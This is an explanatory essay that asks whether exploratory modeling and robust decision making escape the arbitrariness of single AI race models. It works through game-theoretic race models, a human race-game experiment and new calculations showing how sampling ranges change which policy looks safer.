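# Does exploratory modeling escape the arbitrariness of single AI race models?

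## What exploratory modeling does and what its critics say

An AI race model is a formal model, usually a game, in which rival developers or states trade safety against the chance of reaching powerful AI first. Its builder makes assumptions about the number of rivals, how much caution slows them down and what the winner gains, then works out how much risk the rivals will take and which policies would reduce it.

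Nobody can check those assumptions against past races, because no race to powerful AI has yet finished. In *Exploratory Modeling and the Use of Simulation for Policy Analysis*, a paper for the American research institute RAND, Steven Bankes (1992) described the same problem in combat modeling, where nobody can stage World War III several times to settle a question. He listed the circumstances that rule out testing a model against reality: experiments are impossible, historical data are thin, theory is immature, analysts can only guess the starting conditions, or small errors in the inputs grow into large errors in the results. Most of these apply to models of an AI race.

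Exploratory modeling, an approach Bankes proposed, means running one or more models many times under different assumptions. The aim is to see which conclusions depend on which assumptions, rather than to predict. If a policy for an AI race looks good only when the leader is far ahead, many runs can reveal this when a single run would not. Critics answer that the runs rest on choices as arbitrary as the ones they replace.

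Exploratory modeling is meant for situations of deep uncertainty, in which the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities of its inputs, or how to value outcomes. A roulette player does not face deep uncertainty, because she knows the odds even though she cannot tell where the ball will land. The philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, describe an influential scale of uncertainty by W. E. Walker and colleagues. Under "statistical uncertainty", probabilities adequately describe what people do not know. Under "scenario uncertainty", people know a range of outcomes but cannot attach probabilities to them. Below that is "recognized ignorance", where even the scenarios have a weak scientific basis, and at the bottom is "total uncertainty", where people do not know that they do not know. Exploratory modeling is best suited to scenario uncertainty,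 and how much further down the scale it can be used is disputed.

### From combat simulation to robust decision making

Bankes wrote when military analysts were building ever larger simulations. His paper begins its argument with a fable in which the Joint Chiefs commission a combat model that includes every factor anyone can think of. The program grows to several million lines of code with hundreds of thousands of inputs, and setting up a run takes so long that the staff can manage only a few. Eventually the project fails because of its size, and work begins at once on a successor. Hodges, another RAND researcher, had already argued in *Six (or So) Things You Can Do with a Bad Model* that most of the central models in combat analysis could never be adequately tested. People used them anyway, sometimes fruitfully, without any theory of how to do so.

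In the journal article *Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis* (1993), Bankes distinguished two uses of a model. The familiar use is to consolidate knowledge into a package that predicts how a system will behave. This works for a digital wind tunnel because engineers can compare its output with experiments. Where no such comparison is possible, he argued, a run is an experiment on the model itself, and the analyst learns only what follows if the assumptions are true. The analyst then has good reason to try many models rather than stick to one.

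Robust decision making, or RDM, turned this idea into a procedure. Researchers at RAND developed it around 2000, and Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Bankes set it out in a 2003 book. It uses exploratory modeling to stress-test policies and find those that do acceptably across many futures. Mogensen and Thorstad quote a 2006 article in which Lempert and colleagues deny that RDM determines the best strategy, and a 2019 account in which Lempert calls it a method for helping people frame a problem. But the same researchers also recommend robustness as a standard for choosing under deep uncertainty, which is advice about which policy to pick.

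*Human-Simulation Interaction* (2026) applies Bankes's distinction to policy simulations built from language-model agents. It argues that these simulations are valuable because many plausible runs can show when a strategy succeeds or fails.

### The procedure, step by step

At the start of an RDM study, decision-makers and analysts list the uncertain inputs they can't control, the policies the decision-makers could adopt, the relationships in the model that turn inputs and policies into outcomes, and the measures they will use to judge success. For an AI race, the inputs might include the leader's head start and the time lost to safety work. The relationships would include the rule that determines who wins.

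The analysts next set a range for each uncertain input, from the lowest value it can take to the highest. Mogensen and Thorstad describe an early example, a 2000 study of climate policy by Robalino and Lempert. It compared a carbon tax, subsidies for cleaner technology and a mix of the two in a simulated economy whose many energy users made their own decisions. Some inputs had a good single estimate, such as the pre-industrial concentration of carbon in the atmosphere. Others had only a range, such as the response of economic growth to the cost of energy, which could lie anywhere between 0 and 0.1.

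Each complete set of input values defines one possible future, so thirty inputs with three values each give about 200 trillion futures. Analysts therefore work with a sample. Robalino and Lempert used a genetic algorithm, a search procedure that recombines promising candidates over many rounds, to choose 1,611 futures to represent the rest. They then identified the five inputs that mattered most to the decision, held the others at their mean values, and compared the policies across the futures. The mix could beat the tax alone if energy users differed in their preferences and either new technologies offered large returns to scale or users could learn about them by adopting them.

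RDM finds patterns in its database of runs through scenario discovery, a statistical search for the few conditions that best describe the futures in which a policy fails. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) illustrates the method with a Californian water agency's long-range plan. RAND ran the plan through 200 futures and counted as a failure any in which the total cost was at least 20 percent above the best estimate. The plan failed in 120. Of six uncertain inputs, three accounted for the failures: a drop of at least 10 percent in precipitation, a drop of at least 3 percent in the amount soaking into the region's aquifers, and larger climate effects on imported water than the agency expected. These conditions caused failure only in combination, so an analyst who varied one input at a time would have missed the problem.

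Lempert and colleagues call this running the analysis backward. In a conventional study, analysts predict the future and then look for the best plan. In RDM, they start with a plan, look for futures in which it fails, revise it, and run the analysis again. In the water case, they kept the same early investments but added a check every five years on the gap between supply and demand, with corrective action if the gap grew too wide. Failures fell from about 120 to about 30. Robalino and Lempert also searched the full space of inputs for counterexamples to their own recommendation.

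### Four ways to score robustness

At some point in this cycle, the analysts have to define "does well across many futures". They do this with a robustness metric, a rule that turns a policy's results across those futures into one score. Suppose they test two policies for an AI race, A and B, in three futures that differ in how far ahead the leading developer is. The invented results run from 0 to 100, and 50 or more is acceptable.

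| Policy | Large lead | Small lead | No lead | Share acceptable | Average | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85 | 45 | 35 | 1 of 3 | 55 | 35 | 20 |
| B | 40 | 55 | 55 | 2 of 3 | 50 | 40 | 45 |

The share of futures with acceptable results doesn't reflect how far each result is above or below the acceptable threshold. The average reflects every point and weights the three futures equally. The worst case depends only on a policy's lowest result. Regret is how much worse a policy does in a given future than the best available policy for that future. In the future with a large lead, B scores 40 and A scores 85, so B's regret is 45, its largest in any of the three futures.

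B has acceptable outcomes in a larger share of futures and a better worst case, while A has a better average and a lower maximum regret. It is reasonable to judge by either pair of measures, and the runs cannot show which pair a government should care about.

RDM studies often use regret, as do other studies of climate policy. In *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026), researchers derive the best policy under each of 100 model structures, then choose the one whose largest regret across the structures is smallest. Within each structure, they average over the inputs using probabilities. They don't assign probabilities to the structures themselves because they see no strong consensus on which is right.

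### Three charges

Critics say first that exploratory modeling still depends on the modeler's priors, which now enter through the choice of futures to sample. A prior is a belief about how likely different possibilities are, held before seeing the evidence at hand. If the table included two more futures in which the leader is far ahead, with the same results as the existing one, A would do acceptably in three of five futures and B in two of five. Their ranking by acceptable share would flip only because the analyst sampled one region more densely, which has the same effect as giving that region a higher probability.

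Mogensen and Thorstad find this resemblance in a forerunner of the method, a robustness measure that Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta published in 1972. It counts the acceptable outcomes that a first decision leaves open. Its inventors acknowledged that it gives the same answers as treating all outcomes as equally likely and valuing each at one if acceptable and zero if not. Mogensen and Thorstad find it hard to evade the objection that analysts who count futures, exactly one of which will come true, are "smuggling in probabilities via the back door".

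Metrics that do not count futures still depend on the range the analyst chooses. If the analyst leaves out the future with a large lead as implausible, B beats A on all four metrics. Choosing among models raises the same problem, since somebody has to decide which ones are plausible enough to run. Bankes himself wrote that the sampling would need human judgment about which uncertainties to investigate first. In the comments under *model based policy analysis under deep uncertainty*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a defender of these methods grants that the arbitrariness objection is justified. The defender answers that there are methods and "judgment calls" for handling it, but a critic would say that those judgment calls are themselves the prior.

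Critics also object that exploratory modeling misses unknown unknowns, the possibilities that nobody building the analysis thought of. Widening the range of an existing variable does not add them. If a race model has two players and no variable for the theft of a developer's system, ten thousand runs will include no third player and no theft. The computer's search for counterexamples does not help, because it covers only the dimensions that the modelers built in. The omissions are also unlikely to be random. Bankes complained that modelers work out in detail whatever they know how to model and ignore what is difficult, which biases the results in a consistent direction. On this view, a large ensemble, the whole set of runs or models that an analysis examines, can be worse than a single model, because its size suggests that little has been left out, and a minister told that a policy held up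 in 98 percent of futures may not ask who chose those futures.

The remaining criticism is that exploratory modeling gives decision-makers more than they can use. An exploratory study produces a database, a set of trade-offs and a choice of metric, whereas a single race model produces a conclusion that an official can repeat in a meeting. Helgeson (2018), in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, is sympathetic to these methods but warns that the tools are often technically complex and computationally demanding, and wants qualified outsiders to inspect how they work. Users must also choose basic settings. The 2003 book defines a robust strategy as one with small regret over a wide range of plausible futures, but Mogensen and Thorstad could find no guidance on how small the regret must be. They presume that decision-makers must set the threshold themselves.

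When analysts simplify a problem, as Robalino and Lempert did by narrowing theirs to five inputs, they make part of the decision by choosing what to leave out. Critics can then object that officials either get everything and cannot absorb it, or get a summary and must trust the people who wrote it.

### The general reply

Defenders of exploratory modeling claim that it makes assumptions explicit so that others can challenge them, not that it eliminates them. A single race model also has a range for each parameter, but that range contains only one value, and a reader may never learn how much the results depend on it.

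Lempert and colleagues give an example from American terrorism insurance. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress guaranteed insurers against losses from very large attacks, and in 2007 it had to decide whether to renew the guarantee. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury estimated that renewal would cost taxpayers money, but both assumed that without the guarantee, a future Congress would pay nothing to uninsured owners after a large attack. RAND varied that payment from 0 to 100 percent of uninsured losses, along with 16 other inputs, over thousands of model runs. In those runs, the guarantee saved taxpayers money over a very wide range of assumptions, and almost any payment above zero would have changed the two agencies' answer.

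This example is a good one, but it comes from an advocate, since RAND developed the method. The analysts varied a percentage, which has natural endpoints, so nobody could accuse them of choosing a convenient range. Race models rarely have this advantage, because there are no natural limits on quantities like how much a developer loses by being cautious.

Exploratory modeling therefore answers the charge about priors by having the parties ask what they would have to believe to reject one policy and choose another, rather than what is likely. Someone who thinks a large lead improbable can see from the table above that this belief is what favors B, and can defend it. Robalino and Lempert similarly mapped which policy did better under different probabilities of severe climate damage, so readers could apply their own probabilities.

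Defenders of exploratory modeling concede a good deal about unknown unknowns. The 2003 book acknowledges that nobody can determine in advance every factor that will matter, and it has participants keep adding new futures and strategies as the work goes on. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, assumes that experts and decision-makers are sure to be surprised. He argues that in such conditions, analysis built on prediction can undermine trust and hinder good decisions. He wants to replace it with model pluralism, which means using several models without treating any as the authority, and "deliberation with analysis", in which the parties set goals, study the runs, and then return to their goals and options in light of what they learned. He doesn't see surprise as a reason to do without experts, and in an essay for a general audience, *How Do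 You Give Expert Advice in Transformational Times?* (2025), he writes that unaided intuition will fail.

Defenders respond to the worry about overload by saying that officials were never supposed to read the database. Helgeson thinks these methods contribute most before the final choice, when people work out which options and contingencies to consider. Bankes thought a study should produce an argument, perhaps with a few computed steps, that a reader could inspect and find convincing on its own. He compared the computer to a blackboard, which helps people work through the details of an argument but doesn't give them a reason to believe it.

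## How one assumption decides what a race model concludes

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an AI race model that later researchers have extended, borrowed from and disputed. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between zero and some maximum, and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins outright. The probability that the winner's AI avoids disaster equals the winner's safety level, so a winner that chose 0.7 has a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster.

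Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 minus its enmity, which measures how much it minds losing. At an enmity of 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own.

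### When knowing the rivals makes a race more dangerous

They compared three situations: no team knows any capability, including its own; each team knows only its own; and every team knows everyone's. The first was always the safest. At the highest enmity the third was the most dangerous, which surprised them, since one might expect rivals who know each other's capabilities to panic less.

A race between two teams with an enmity of 1 shows why. Suppose the leader has a capability of 0.9, the laggard has 0.8, and both know it. The laggard gains nothing from the leader's success, so it will drop every precaution if that might win the race. To stay ahead, the leader must keep its safety level no higher than its lead of 0.1, which makes the chance of disaster 90 percent. If each team knew only its own capability, the leader would choose a safety level of 0.45 in equilibrium, and the chance of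 disaster would fall to 55 percent. Knowledge helps when the lead is large. Against a laggard with a capability of 0.1, a leader that knows its position can choose a safety level of 0.8 and still win. But at high enmity, knowledge increases the risk of disaster overall, because the harm in close races outweighs the benefit in lopsided ones.

Armstrong and colleagues found exceptions. Public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity is low and capability matters little compared with risk-taking. They therefore advised encouraging teams to share what they know in those conditions, and to keep it secret where enmity or the importance of capability is higher. They added that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

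Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, kept almost all of these rules for a race between two states but made the winner partly a matter of chance. If the two scores are k₁ and k₂, the first state wins with probability

e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂)).

The number m is the decisiveness of the race, meaning how much a small lead improves a state's chance of winning. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins 52 percent of the time if m is 1, 62 percent if m is 5, 73 percent if m is 10 and 99 percent if m is 50. The rule that Armstrong and colleagues used, in which the higher score always wins, is the extreme case where m grows without limit.

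The finding about public knowledge can reverse away from that extreme. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that, with an enmity of 0.9 and capabilities between 0 and 1.44, public knowledge was riskier than private knowledge when m was above about 6 and safer when m was below that. When m is about 6, a state with a lead of 0.1 wins about 65 percent of the time.

The reversal comes from how states respond when cutting corners helps them less. In a highly decisive race, two states that know they are nearly level will both drop their precautions, because the smallest advantage decides who wins. As luck matters more, they have less reason to do this and quickly restore their precautions. States that know only their own capability adjust more slowly. A weak one still suspects that it is behind and still gambles on cutting corners, and luck now gives it a better chance of winning with its unsafe system.

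The advice changes too. Emery-Xu and colleagues favor openness about capabilities in early research or a new field, when progress is uncertain, and see a case for secrecy near the finish. Their example for openness is the missile race of the 1950s. Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal without proving it, and American officials, who believed they were behind, built missiles in a hurry. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. The researchers suggest that credible disclosure might have prevented the race. Their example of the opposite danger is the satellite race, in which the Soviet Union publicly revealed its capabilities with Sputnik and the United States rushed to catch up. These cases show that the mechanism is plausible, but the researchers chose them to fit the model, and the cases don't show how decisive an AI race would be.

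Emery-Xu and colleagues concede that decisiveness is hard to quantify, and they infer it from how certain the participants sounded. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, which they interpret as a sign of low decisiveness. By 1942 the range had narrowed a great deal. An official deciding today whether AI developers should publish their capabilities would need to make a similar judgment about decisiveness in AI, and informed people would disagree about it.

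Some of the 2013 results still hold after the change. In both models, a race in which no side knows any side's capability, including its own, is never more dangerous than one in which each side knows its own, and more enmity never makes a race safer. Readers can learn a good deal about which conclusions to trust by comparing the two models.

An analyst could have run the older model with every level of enmity and every spread of capabilities, and the higher score would still have won every run. Decisiveness was not an input because the rule for winning fixed it at infinity. Someone had to notice that this rule was an assumption before Emery-Xu and colleagues could turn it into a variable and explore it in the way Bankes had in mind.

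### An equilibrium that no choice of inputs removes

RAND has published its own race models, which are traditional single models. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, describe theirs as "mathematically neutral" and offer it as common ground for policymakers who disagree. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can substitute for human thinking in most or all tasks of economic or military importance.

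Two countries each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that puts less effort into reducing risk. Exactly one will develop AGI. That country receives A and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of developing AGI. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x, which is less than one half. Both countries also lose c, which represents catastrophic risk, if at least one accelerates. One country's expected payoffs are as follows.

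| | Rival keeps to baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Country keeps to baseline | 0.5A + 0.5B | xA + (1 − x)B − c |
| Country accelerates | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 0.5A + 0.5B − c |

Take the left-hand column first, where the rival holds back. By accelerating, the country gains (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is its extra chance of coming first multiplied by what first place is worth, and it loses c. If

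(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c,

the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by accelerating whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both held back. If c is the larger side, they are in a coordination game. Mutual restraint is now stable, because a country that broke away would lose by it.

In an invented example, A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.25, so the left side of the condition is 20. With c at 10, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. With c at 30, each country expects 60 if both hold back and 50 if it alone accelerates, so neither has a reason to accelerate first.

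In the right-hand column, where the rival accelerates, c is the same whichever pace the country chooses, so the country's gain from accelerating is just (0.5 − x)(A − B). Abraham and colleagues assume that x is below one half and that first place is worth more than second, which makes this gain positive. In the example it is 20, even if c rises to 30 million. Mutual acceleration is therefore a Nash equilibrium at every combination of inputs that their assumptions allow, including those that produce the prisoner's dilemma and the coordination game.

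An analyst could run this game through a million futures, using the widest ranges anyone proposed for A, B, x and c, and mutual acceleration would be an equilibrium in every one. That result would come from a single assumption about the payoffs, even though it would look unusually robust. The game imposes the whole cost as soon as the first country accelerates and adds nothing when the second one joins.

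Suppose instead that the second country to accelerate imposes a further cost, d, on both countries. Joining the race now brings a net gain of (0.5 − x)(A − B) − d. In the example, mutual acceleration stops being an equilibrium once d exceeds 20. Both countries then hold back if c is also above 20, but if c is below 20, one accelerates and the other stays out, a pattern game theorists call chicken. With d included, chicken arises from ordinary numbers, although Abraham and colleagues dismiss it in an appendix as generally unrealistic for AGI because their version requires odd assumptions, such as a negative cost of acceleration.

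An extra cost of this kind makes sense if the danger comes from the system that gets built, as it does in the 2013 model. Abraham and colleagues distinguish a riskier AGI, which comes from the accelerated strategy, from a safer one, which comes from the baseline, so the countries should incur a cost C only when an accelerating country wins. When one country accelerates, it wins with probability 1 − x, and the expected cost is (1 − x)C. When both accelerate, a risky system is certain and the cost is C, which is xC more than with one accelerator.

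With the same invented numbers and C at 100, a country that joins its rival in accelerating gains 20 from a better chance at first place and loses 25 from the added danger. A country that accelerates first gains 20 and loses 75. Holding back is therefore better whatever the rival does, and neither country races. Under RAND's rule, with the same prizes, the same odds and c also at 100, mutual acceleration remains an equilibrium.

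Abraham and colleagues acknowledge in their list of limitations that the game would change if two accelerating countries created more catastrophic risk than one. They also list unequal payoffs, more than two players, an advantage to coming second, and countries that perceive the risks differently. Readers are therefore warned, but the list doesn't show which caveats would overturn the conclusion and which would only adjust it. The arithmetic above answers that question for one of them.

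In their longer version of the game, the countries choose a pace in every round, and each collects a return from ordinary AI progress until AGI arrives. Mutual acceleration can then fail if a country that keeps to the baseline against an accelerating rival earns enough extra in the meantime. In the running example, if AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, an extra return of 3 per round would be enough. When Abraham and colleagues analyze strategies that punish a country for breaking ranks, they assume in a footnote that matching an accelerating rival is always the better choice. A wide search over the inputs could therefore find an exception here, provided the analyst did not carry over that assumption.

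### Whether a worse disaster makes rivals more careful

A government thinking of publicizing the dangers of AI would want to know whether fear of a larger catastrophe slows a race. The published models differ on this because they are structured differently.

Abraham and colleagues conclude that a large enough cost makes mutual restraint stable but does not remove the bad equilibrium. They therefore recommend that the United States and China build a shared understanding of the risks and ways to verify each other's restraint. They list Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman among the researchers who have analyzed when cooperation is both desirable and stable. Katzke and Futerman call a race to superintelligence self-defeating in the subtitle of their paper *The Manhattan Trap*.

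*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion about deterrence. Two players are close to deploying AGI, and the first to deploy wins a prize. Let V be the value of the prize, π the probability that the system is safe, D each player's loss in a disaster, and I the investment needed to deploy. If the loser gets no share of the prize, the leader's expected payoff is πV − (1 − π)D − I and the follower's is −(1 − π)D. The disaster term is the same in both, so it cancels when a player compares them, and deploying first is better whenever πV exceeds I.

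Suppose π is 0.5, I is 10 and D is 100. A player will deploy once the prize is worth more than 20, even though deployment has a negative expected payoff until the prize is worth 120. Raising D to 1,000 moves the break-even prize to 1,020, but the player still deploys at anything above 20. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region" and concludes that a smaller disaster serving as a warning shot would not slow the race. If each player believes its own safety work is better than its rival's, a larger D even makes both hurry. Tan proposes legal liability for unsafe deployment and an agreement to share the winnings.

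Tan's subtraction resembles the one in the right-hand column of the RAND table. In both, the rival is already going ahead, so the shared loss, D, cancels out. When comparing the two models, Tan explicitly describes the rival's acceleration as the default rather than something a player might deter. If a player that waited could expect the rival to wait too, waiting would avoid the disaster and D would count in full. Tan makes a similar point about nuclear deterrence, where waiting means survival and a more destructive war does discourage a first strike. The dispute with RAND is about whether one side's restraint can lead the other to hold back, and trying more values of D will not settle it.

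*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also published by RAND, builds a game between the United States and China one feature at a time. In the first version, cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium is for each country to sabotage the other. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that might follow from AGI breakthroughs, repeated play and preemptive strikes, and each of these makes the situation less stable. Root finds possible conditions for cooperation only after adding the last feature, a risk to everyone that accumulates over time, so stopping one step earlier would have led to a much bleaker conclusion.

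Someone who read only one of these papers could conclude, depending on which one, that a frightening report on AI risk would help, would make no difference, or might help if the danger built up gradually. Each conclusion follows from its paper's assumptions.

### Players who do not play the equilibrium

Every model so far also assumes that the players will find an equilibrium and stick to it. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analyzed the choices of 338 people who played a race game online in pairs, each in the role of a company. In every round a player chose either safe development, which moved the company forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one. The player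 ahead at the end won a prize worth £2, on top of small payments for each round.

A winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The probability of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which that player had chosen unsafe development. The researchers set the maximum probability at 10 percent for some pairs, 60 percent for others and 90 percent for the rest.

In theory, this difference should have had a very large effect. Fernández Domingos and Han worked out the equilibria for players with four possible strategies: always safe, always unsafe, and two that copy the opponent's last move after opening with a safe or an unsafe choice. At 10 and 60 percent, both players develop unsafely throughout in equilibrium. At 90 percent, the only equilibrium has both players open safely and then copy each other, so both stay safe. Fernández Domingos and Han also built an evolutionary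 model, in which higher-earning strategies spread through a population by imitation. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) gives the evolutionary model's predictions at the main reference setting, and the table below compares them with what people did.

| Maximum chance of a setback | Predicted unsafe play | Unsafe play by participants |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 99.2 percent | 64 percent |
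| 60 percent | 98.0 percent | 56 percent |
| 90 percent | 1.9 percent | 56 percent |

The predicted collapse in unsafe play between the second and third rows did not happen. The planned test, which compared the 60 and 90 percent groups, found no significant difference. Players' choices depended more on the opponent's previous move. They were more likely to choose unsafe development after the opponent had done so, and tended to choose it more when they were behind. Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned the analyses that found these patterns, and they caution against reading them as proof of cause.

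Pham and colleagues had language models play the same game. Over the first five rounds, the share of unsafe choices ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Opus 5 at 33 percent and people at 56 percent. Some of that spread may reflect confusion about the game. In a separate test, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22 percent of the time. Renaming the two choices without changing the rules could also alter how it played.

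Governments and AI companies may behave quite differently from people playing for a few pounds, or from language models prompted to act as executives. The setback in this game also affects only the winner, whereas the race models above are mostly about disasters that everyone shares. Still, equilibrium predicted the participants' behavior badly even though they knew the payoffs and probabilities, which is more than the parties to a real race would know. Assuming equilibrium play is a substantive claim about the players, and a modeler could reasonably run the same race with players who copy each other or gamble when they fall behind.

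The conclusion also depends on which strategies players can choose. If they can only always play safe or always play unsafe, mutual safety is an equilibrium in this game once the maximum chance of a setback passes about 52 percent. When Fernández Domingos and Han added the two copying strategies, always playing safe was no longer an equilibrium at any of their three risk levels. Against an opponent who always plays safe, a player who opens with one unsafe move and then copies the opponent finishes half a step ahead every time and wins at very little risk.

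### How little exploration of AI races exists

Researchers have begun to vary the inputs of race models systematically, mostly within one model family, meaning models that share a structure and differ only in their input values. Fernández Domingos and Han varied the maximum chance of a setback across its range in their evolutionary model. Always playing unsafe dominated when that maximum was below about 20 percent, opening unsafe and then copying dominated from there to about 60 percent, and opening safe and then copying dominated above that. They also varied how strongly players imitate success and how often they switch strategy at random.

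The predictions were stable over a wide range of random switching as long as imitation of success was strong, with the relevant parameter above 1. The sweep was useful because it showed where the model's predictions hold. The experiment then suggested that people fall far outside that range, because the setting that best matched the human participants put the parameter at 0.01.

Emery-Xu and colleagues went a little further by varying the rule for winning as well as the level of enmity. They also varied whose precautions count. In their main model, only the winner's precautions affect the risk of disaster. When they let the loser's precautions matter too, as could happen if both sides run dangerous tests during the race, the risk rose.

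In these sweeps, the researchers vary one or a few inputs to understand a model. A robust decision making study would also stress-test specific policies, such as mandatory disclosure or a verified slowdown. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published such a study of an AI race. Free tools such as the EMA Workbench can already generate possible futures and search for those where a policy fails, so software isn't the obstacle.

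The harder task would be deciding what to vary. A study that varied only A, B, x and c would keep RAND's rule about who bears the burden of acceleration, and one that varied only enmity and capability would still assume that luck plays no part in the race. To expose the disagreements in this literature, an analyst would have to compare models with different rules about whether luck can beat a higher score, whether danger comes only from the winner's system or from every accelerated program, and whether rivals respond to restraint or go ahead regardless.

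## Whether a range without probabilities is still a prior

An analyst who explores a race model may insist that she has set only a range for each uncertain input and has no view about which values in it are likely. Critics say she has brought in a prior anyway. Their claim is partly arithmetical, and calculation can settle that part.

### What even sampling assumes

Suppose an input runs from 0 to 5 and the analyst tries a thousand evenly spaced values. If a policy does well exactly when the input is above 2, she will report that it does well in 60 percent of futures. A colleague who believed every value from 0 to 5 was equally likely and no other value was possible would do the same calculation and conclude that the policy has a 60 percent probability of doing well. Decision theorists call the colleague's approach the Laplace criterion, which treats all the possibilities as equally likely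 and chooses the option with the best average result.

Assumptions about values outside a range can matter as much as assumptions about values inside it. *Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions* (Sriver, Lempert and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from the fifth report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science. For a future with very high emissions, the report gave a "likely" sea-level rise of 0.52 to 0.98 meters by 2100. The scientists who wrote the sea-level chapter later stressed that there was roughly a one-third probability of a result outside those limits. An analyst who sampled only within them would give those outcomes no weight.

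What counts as sampling evenly also depends on how the analyst expresses the input. Suppose a rival developer needs between one and four years to catch up with the leader. If the analyst samples the number of years evenly, the rival catches up within two years in a third of her runs. She could just as well describe the rival by its speed, the fraction of the gap it closes each year, which lies between 0.25 and 1. If she samples speed evenly, the rival catches up within two years in two-thirds of the runs, even though the range and the information about the rival are the same.

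A defender of exploratory modeling can accept this and reply that a count of runs describes only the runs. That is correct until somebody uses the count to choose a policy, so the next question is how much the choice of policy can depend on the count.

### The two-team race over different ranges

The race model of Armstrong and colleagues is simple enough to show this exactly. They give formulas for the risk of disaster but do not compare policies across ranges, so the comparison below is a new calculation from their formulas. It assumes two teams with an enmity of 0.5, so each values the other's success half as much as its own. It compares publishing, where both teams know both capabilities, with secrecy, where each team knows only its own.

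The uncertain input is the importance of capability, m. (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager used m for decisiveness instead.) Each team's capability lies between 0 and m, while a team can gain at most 1 by dropping all its precautions. Cutting corners can therefore easily decide the race when m is small, but it rarely does when m is 10.

Under secrecy, a team with capability x chooses a safety level of x/1.5, or complete safety if x is above 1.5. At that level, the benefit of a slightly better chance of winning exactly offsets the added danger if it wins. The more capable team always wins, and averaging over its possible capabilities gives the risk of disaster:

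1 − m/2.25 when m is at most 1.5, and 0.75/m² above that.

Under publishing, the leader chooses a safety level of twice its lead, up to complete safety. A rival that cut its own precautions enough to overtake would then gain nothing by it. Averaging over the possible leads gives a risk of

1 − m/1.5 when m is at most 0.5, and 0.5/m − 1/(12m²) above that.

When m is 1, the risk is 56 percent under secrecy and 42 percent under publishing. When m is 5, it is 3 percent under secrecy and 10 percent under publishing. Armstrong and colleagues explain that the order reverses because only teams of low capability take risks under secrecy, so a reckless winner requires both teams to be weak, and the chance of that shrinks with the square of m. Under publishing, the leader takes risks when the race is close, and the chance of a close race shrinks only in proportion to m. The two policies are equally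 risky, at 27 percent, when m is 5/3. Publishing is safer below that value and secrecy is safer above it.

Now suppose that an analyst does not know m and samples it. The table shows the results for six ways of doing so.

| Range of m | Sampled evenly in | Futures in which publishing is safer | Average risk, publishing | Average risk, secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | m | 83% | 0.49 | 0.56 |
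| 0 to 5 | m | 33% | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| 0 to 10 | m | 17% | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| 0.1 to 10 | m | 16% | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| 0.1 to 10 | logarithm of m | 61% | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| 0.1 to 10 | 1/m | 95% | 0.78 | 0.83 |

Only the top of the range changes in the first three rows. Two analysts could use the model correctly and still reach opposite conclusions. One who set the top at 2 could tell a minister that publishing is safer in five futures out of six, and one who set it at 10 could say that secrecy is safer in five out of six.

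The last three rows have the same endpoints but sample the range between them differently. Sampling evenly on a logarithmic scale puts as many runs between 0.1 and 1 as between 1 and 10, and is a common choice when an input could vary a hundredfold. Sampling evenly in 1/m is natural for someone who thinks of the input as the importance of cutting corners. The share of futures that favors publishing climbs from 16 to 95 percent across the three rows, although an analyst using any of these sampling methods would say they had assumed nothing about which values were likely.

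The choice of range also affects which policy has the lower average risk. With m sampled evenly, publishing has the lower average on the range from 0 to 2, and secrecy has a slightly lower average on the range from 0 to 5. The switch happens when the top of the range passes about 4.0, but secrecy becomes safer in more than half of futures when the top passes about 3.3. An analyst who happened to stop at 3.5 would find secrecy safer in most futures and publishing safer on average.

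### Results that the sampling does not move

The crossing point stays at 5/3 in every row. Changing the endpoints or the spacing of the runs only changes how many runs fall on each side of it. An analyst who works in logarithms or in 1/m will write the point differently, but publishing will still be safer on the same side of it. The range matters here only because it has to include the crossing. Someone who stopped at 1.5 would find publishing safer everywhere and might never learn about the boundary.

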